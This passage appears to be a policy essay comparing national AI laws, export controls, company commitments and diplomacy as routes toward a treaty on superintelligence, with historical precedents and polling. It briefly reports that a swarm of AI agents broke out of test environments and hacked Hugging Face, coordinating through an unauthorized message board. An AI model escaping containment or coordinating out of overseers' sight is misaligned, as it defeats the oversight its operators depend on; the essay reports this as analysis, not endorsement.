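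The statement is also weaker than the bill. It describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, but doesn't mention a ban or a treaty. Ministers decide what the government supports, and by lgonza's figures they held at least 530 meetings with the AI industry and its supporters between late 2024 and the end of 2025, compared with about one with ControlAI.

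### State laws and the fight over them

Other campaigners prefer modest laws that legislators can pass now and strengthen later. Recent American experience partly supports this approach. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024 but signed SB 53 a year later. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires published frameworks, but it sets a 72-hour reporting deadline and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as a first among the states.

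So far, though, states have mostly strengthened disclosure rules, which let companies read each other's safety plans but don't stop them from racing. None of the three laws sets a level of danger at which a company must stop. An earlier version of the RAISE Act would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but negotiators removed that clause. Under SB 53, a company that finds its own framework inconvenient can publish a weaker one and explain why.

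The laws do create some things a treaty would need, such as experienced auditors and a habit of reporting incidents. California also requires developers to tell the state regularly about risks from models they use only internally, and the most dangerous work may involve those models.

Congress could override state AI laws, which lawyers call preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ban on such laws from a budget bill. President Trump tried an executive order that December instead. The privacy group EPIC argues that no president or agency can erase state laws and has contested every attempt since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

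In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. In exchange, the leading laboratories would have to undergo audits twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that a safety group said the draft did too little about advanced AI, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours.

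That rejection may have been a mistake from a safety point of view, since Illinois will require only one audit a year and no state can supervise the whole industry. But three years is a long time in AI, and states would have lost the power to respond. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the Democrats' midterm victory but thinks a federal standard could follow.

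### Whether rules spread abroad

EU rules often influence companies outside Europe, a pattern the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the "Brussels effect". Companies want European customers, and when making two versions of a product costs too much, they follow the European rules everywhere. Foreign legislators sometimes copy the rules as well.

Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024), in *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, hoped for a similar "London Effect", which depends on the UK first passing a law that others can follow. The Labour Party's manifesto had promised binding regulation of the most powerful models. More than a year after the party took office, LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) complained that the government still hadn't introduced a bill. In October 2026 the government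 was struggling to agree on how far its rules should go, according to Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, generally those trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, to assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and guard the models against theft. The European Commission couldn't impose fines under these rules until August 2026. In November 2025, it proposed delaying separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

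Companies have responded unevenly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which explains how to comply. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, Meta refused to sign, and no Chinese developer was among the first signatories. In 2024 Meta had withheld some new models from Europe, blaming unpredictable regulation. There is some evidence of rules spreading, though mostly rules on how to document risks. In 2025 OpenAI asked California to treat companies that had signed the European code as meeting the state's requirements.

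Rules on training should spread more easily than rules on release. A company trains a model once, at great expense, and sells it everywhere, so a rule on training affects customers in every country. But the company can meet a European rule on release by making a separate version for Europe or by not releasing the model there. The AI Act applies mainly to models that companies put on the European market, and it exempts military uses and most research before release. A company that built superintelligence in California and kept it for internal use might never come under the Act. The Brussels effect could therefore make commercial AI safer without doing much about the race to build superintelligence.

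### Export controls as time and leverage

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines to China since October 2022, and Anthropic wants tighter restrictions. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Dario Amodei argued that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips to build, and that the United States and its allies might gain a lasting lead if China couldn't get them. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he described that lead as a buffer that democracies could use to build powerful AI more carefully. The controls also handicap Anthropic's Chinese competitors, though that doesn't make the argument wrong. Like Aschenbrenner's plan, the argument works only if the leader eventually slows down.

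Research on compute governance gives campaigners who want a treaty a better reason to start with national laws. Sastry, Heim and colleagues point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that governments can detect, count and withhold chips much more easily than data or algorithms. Enforcing export controls on chips therefore gives officials practice at the tracking a treaty would need.

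Critics reply that smugglers get around the controls. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Smuggling on that scale shortens the American lead but does not eliminate it.

The effect on rivalry probably matters more. The US controls gave China a strong reason to build its own chip industry. They also invited retaliation. In October 2025, soon after Washington widened its export blacklist, Beijing tightened its controls on rare earths, which chipmakers need. If China ends up with its own supply chain, the US controls will have made compliance with a treaty harder to check.

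Leverage is also useful only if a government trades it for something. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. The US government got no promise about AI safety in exchange. Campaigners who support export controls for their bargaining value should ask what the government would accept for lifting them.

### Company promises that become law

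Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist then working at the Carnegie Endowment, proposed starting with the companies themselves. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Karnofsky suggested that a company should promise that if a model gains a certain dangerous ability, then certain protections will be in place. Until they are, the company delays releasing the model or, if necessary, developing it further. If a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, for example, the company would have to make sure that users couldn't easily get that help. Companies can adopt such promises quickly and correct them as they learn. Regulators can then make the good ones compulsory, and governments can eventually write them into international agreements. (Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and joined the company in 2025.)

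Some of this has happened. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to its model Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people make such weapons. SB 53 later made it a legal duty to publish a safety framework and follow it.

The promises to stop have fared worse. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training on its own if its protections fell behind, arguing that stopping while competitors carried on would not make the world safer. Karnofsky defended the change. Anthropic's reasoning is the race argument applied to companies instead of countries. The companies kept the promises that demanded little of them and weakened those that might have made them lose their position. A law could solve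 that problem within one country, but only if legislators decided for themselves which abilities should trigger which protections.

In May 2023 Sam Altman and two other OpenAI founders wrote that superintelligence would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, able to inspect and restrict the largest projects. But the company had already lobbied the EU to keep general-purpose systems like its own out of the AI Act's high-risk category. It opposed SB 1047 in 2024, saying regulation should come from the federal government, and in March 2025 it asked the White House for relief from state laws. A company gives up very little by supporting a distant treaty, but it has to comply with a state law by a set date.

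By 2026 OpenAI's position had shifted. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) asks Congress to build a national law on the three state laws, a process it calls "reverse federalism", and then to preempt state rules on the same risks. A federal agency would evaluate the most capable models before release but could not block them. In September, Lehane (2026), who runs OpenAI's global affairs, listed the company's priorities in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*: mandatory rules from Congress, state laws until those arrive, standards agreed among laboratories and, last, global standards. Lehane argued that the United States needs credible rules at home before it can lead abroad, and endorsed four California bills, some of which OpenAI had previously declined to support.

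That order suits OpenAI, which would lose far less from evaluations it can overrule than from a ban or a treaty. Its support is still useful to campaigners who put national laws first, because it weakens the claim that safety rules would ruin the industry. It also gives them an easy test of what is politically possible. If Congress won't pass even the rules that a leading AI company asks for, two thirds of the Senate are very unlikely to ratify a treaty that halts the company's main work.

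## What diplomacy has produced so far

On September 23, 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the UN Security Council for international safeguards on the kind of AI their companies build. The Council had discussed AI before, but this was its first meeting on the safety of increasingly capable systems, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France convened the meeting after a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of their test environments in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

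Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, asked for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared way of reporting them, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring what frontier models can do and how risky they are, fast incident reporting, and secure channels for warning other countries about new vulnerabilities. Dario Amodei proposed three areas for cooperation, which Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) lists:

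- narrow agreements that every country can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons
- evaluation and verification systems, so that states can assess frontier models and check each other's commitments
- common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, with a system for notifying other countries of serious incidents

None of these proposals would halt or cap AI development. The ban on AI-designed biological weapons would be the easiest to agree on and would add the least, because a 1972 convention already forbids developing such weapons by any means. Verification would help a later treaty the most, because checking modest promises would teach inspectors part of what they need to check bigger ones. Altman also told the Council that companies shouldn't build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them aligned, monitored and safe. That would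 be a very strict binding rule, and no company could yet meet it for superintelligence.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied for the United States that worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to create new global governance structures, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He wanted governments to build their own expertise and focus cooperation on sharing best practices, as Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* reported. The United States can veto any Security Council resolution, so the Council can't impose rules that Washington opposes.

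### The American and Chinese positions

This was settled policy. A year earlier, Kratsios had told the Council that the United States would "totally reject" centralized control and global governance of AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* that President Trump had used that phrase for international AI oversight the day before the 2026 meeting.

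Earlier administrations were friendlier to international cooperation. Trump's first administration endorsed the OECD's AI principles in 2019. President Biden's administration set up an AI safety institute and sponsored the first UN General Assembly resolution on AI. In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans would keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. But Biden never proposed a binding international limit on frontier AI, relying instead on voluntary promises from companies and export controls against China. A different president would make a treaty easier to discuss, but campaigners would still have to persuade that president to support one.

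China sounds much more willing. Hürriyet Daily News reported that China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted countries to regulate AI more firmly, prepare for emergencies and work together. Fu also described AI as "a shared asset for all humanity", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters.

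None of this is an offer to halt AI development. China's proposed organization would concentrate on coordinating rules and standards and on helping poorer countries get access to AI. Fu also urged countries to promote open-source models, which is China's own approach. Once a company publishes a frontier model, anyone can copy it and train it further, so promoting open-source models would make a halt harder to enforce. China also risks little by supporting global rules while it can count on the United States to block them. Campaigners can't tell how much of the Chinese position is sincere until an American government makes a serious offer.

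The G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, shows how little such positions can commit a country to. Before its technology ministers met in North Carolina in September 2026, the United States pressed members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI, according to Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*. *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (The Star, 2026) reports that every member then endorsed the Carolina Principles, a non-binding American text that favors light regulation. China endorsed them too, although its vice-minister of commerce called at the same meeting for a global governance framework and for the UN to lead on standards, according to Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026).

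The G20 principles leave more room for new regulation than their sponsors probably intended. They recommend using existing rules for each sector where appropriate, and new regulation only for "novel considerations", according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). Kratsios gave commercial drones as an example, because aviation rules were written without them in mind. If drone delivery counts as novel, it would be hard to argue that superintelligence doesn't. Britain, which chairs the G20 in 2027, has said it will seek a single set of global safety standards.

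### What Trump and Xi have agreed

Three days after Trump's speech at the UN, the White House announced an AI agreement with China. The two governments would hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and open a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. The American statement used the name "Super Intelligence" dialogue, after Trump's preferred term for AI of any kind, while the Chinese statement kept "AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

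In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow down.

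Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. By Bessent's account, they agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without a human involved. That covers more than the Biden-Xi statement, which dealt only with nuclear weapons. But it would be very hard to check, because an outside observer can't see whether a person approved an attack. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reported that the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips that week. The leaders were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

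These agreements are small, but they resemble the early steps on MIRI's staged path, and the United States and China reached them within two months while the Security Council agreed on nothing. Trump seems to object to UN oversight much more than to bargaining with Xi. A binding limit on frontier AI is out of reach for now because Trump opposes new guardrails and Xi hasn't offered to accept a limit, but a written agreement on incidents or testing looks achievable.

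### What the weaker instruments have delivered

At the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The summit also led to a scientific report on AI risks, chaired by Bengio, and to the first government safety institutes. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including one Chinese company, Zhipu AI, promised to set limits on the risks they would tolerate and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those limits.

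After that, the summits focused less on safety. About 60 countries, including China, signed the Paris statement of February 2025, which dealt mostly with inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The summits gained signatures by seeking less from governments. When the United States signed again in New Delhi a year later, the declaration was voluntary and largely about spreading the benefits of AI.

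The hacking incidents of 2026 put safety back on the diplomatic agenda. In September, a declaration led by Finland and Norway called for mandatory testing of frontier models and raised the possibility of an international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). On November 9, governments and leading AI companies pledged in Paris to check the strongest models for dangerous abilities and to warn one another when something goes seriously wrong (Teige, 2026, *Finland’s AI Safety Push*). This is more specific than anything governments signed at Bletchley, but it is still a pledge rather than a treaty.

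The safety institutes have probably been the most useful result so far. Nine countries and the EU formed a network of them in November 2024, and its members have run joint tests to learn why different teams get different results from the same model. A treaty would need this kind of expertise. But China isn't a member, and the institutes depend on national politics. In 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the Trump administration turned the American one into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

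The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue on AI governance in August 2025. Every government has a say in the dialogue, but it cannot make rules. When the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against. Soon after the Hugging Face attack, the panel published an account of how the agents had coordinated through an unauthorized message board. This kind of work could help governments agree about the danger, and so make a joint pause easier to negotiate.

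Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, suggested in October 2023 building international AI institutions in stages. He wanted to start with a scientific body like the UN's climate panel, then add an international laboratory for safety research modeled on CERN, the European physics center, and perhaps one day an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Three years later, the scientific body exists, but governments have not built the laboratory or the inspectorate, which would cost more and require them to share control.

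One binding treaty on AI exists, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed at once. It takes effect only after five ratifications, including at least three by members of the Council of Europe, and it had not reached that number by the end of 2025. The convention requires governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they or companies use AI. Governments don't have to apply it to activities that protect national security, and it excludes national defense and mostly exempts research on unreleased systems. Negotiators got a binding text by leaving out nearly everything that campaigners for a treaty on superintelligence care about. The convention sets no limit on compute or capabilities, and a military project to build superintelligence could comply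 with it fully.

### Which came first in earlier cases

Campaigners who favor national laws first often cite the effort to protect the ozone layer. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that CFCs, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the layer. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. Canada, Sweden and Norway adopted similar bans, but the larger European producers resisted, and other uses of CFCs kept growing. The 1987 Montreal Protocol required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments turned the cut into a phase-out.

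The American ban is relevant to AI because it helped give companies a reason to want a treaty. By 1986 American producers feared that Washington would impose further rules on them alone, so they came out in favor of international limits that would also bind their European competitors. The treaty came nine years after the ban, though, and the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 also helped bring it about.

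Biological weapons are a less encouraging precedent. President Nixon renounced them in 1969 and ordered the American stockpile destroyed. This made a treaty easier to sign, and governments agreed on the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The convention had no inspections, and despite the American example, the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its program, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Moscow blamed tainted meat and didn't admit the truth until 1992.

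In nuclear arms control, the United States and the Soviet Union set limits together. In 1972 they negotiated their first caps on missile launchers and missile defenses, which they checked by satellite. Neither had capped its arsenal first and waited for the other. The nearest thing to a national first step came in June 1963, when President Kennedy announced that the United States wouldn't test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states didn't either. Within two months, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had signed a ban on such tests. Krueger's conditional pause works the same way as Kennedy's pledge.

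| | Ozone | Biological weapons | Nuclear arms | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps | US aerosol ban, 1978 | US renunciation, 1969 | Joint US-Soviet limits, 1972 | State disclosure laws, export controls, summit declarations |
| Cost of going first | Low | Low | High | Low for disclosure, high for a halt |
| Substitutes | Other propellants and pump sprays | Nuclear weapons | None | Narrower AI, for some uses |
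| Ease of checking | High, from air samples | Low | High for missile silos | High for large data centers, low for small sites and research |

Three cases can't prove a rule, but they fit a simple explanation, that the United States went first when it had little to lose. Spray cans worked well enough without CFCs, and a country with nuclear weapons had little military use for anthrax. Neither step gave a rival an important lead. A halt to frontier AI would mean giving up much more. Companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars a year in AI, both governments expect military advantages from it, and nothing else promises the same general abilities. The precedents therefore support starting with national rules that would do little to weaken a country's position in the race, such as licensing or incident reporting. Nuclear arms control is the better guide for a halt, and it favors joint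 or conditional commitments.

Compliance with an AI treaty would also be harder to check than compliance with the ozone treaty. CFCs collect in the atmosphere, where anyone with the right instruments can measure them. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and the next year another team traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. Air sampling could not detect a secret training run, so an AI treaty without inspections would be closer to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system.

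### What the public wants

Surveys find large majorities for national rules. In January 2025 YouGov polled about 2,300 British adults on behalf of ControlAI. It found that 87% supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems are safe before release, and 60% supported outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" AI. That spring Gallup asked 3,128 American adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible even with fewer rules. Keeping the rules was the choice of 80%, and 9% chose faster development. Gallup's result is better evidence than YouGov's because its question mentioned that rules could slow development.

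The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, surveyed 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025. Of these, 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. The question didn't specify whether one country or all countries would stop, so the result doesn't show support for a unilateral pause.

International rules are at least as popular as national ones. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, with the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. 76% wanted international laws and regulation and 69% wanted regulation by national governments, so at least 45% wanted both. But "international laws" is a vague phrase, and people who support the general idea might oppose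 a specific measure, such as Chinese inspectors in American data centers.

None of these surveys asked people to choose between an international agreement and national rules, or which their government should pursue first.
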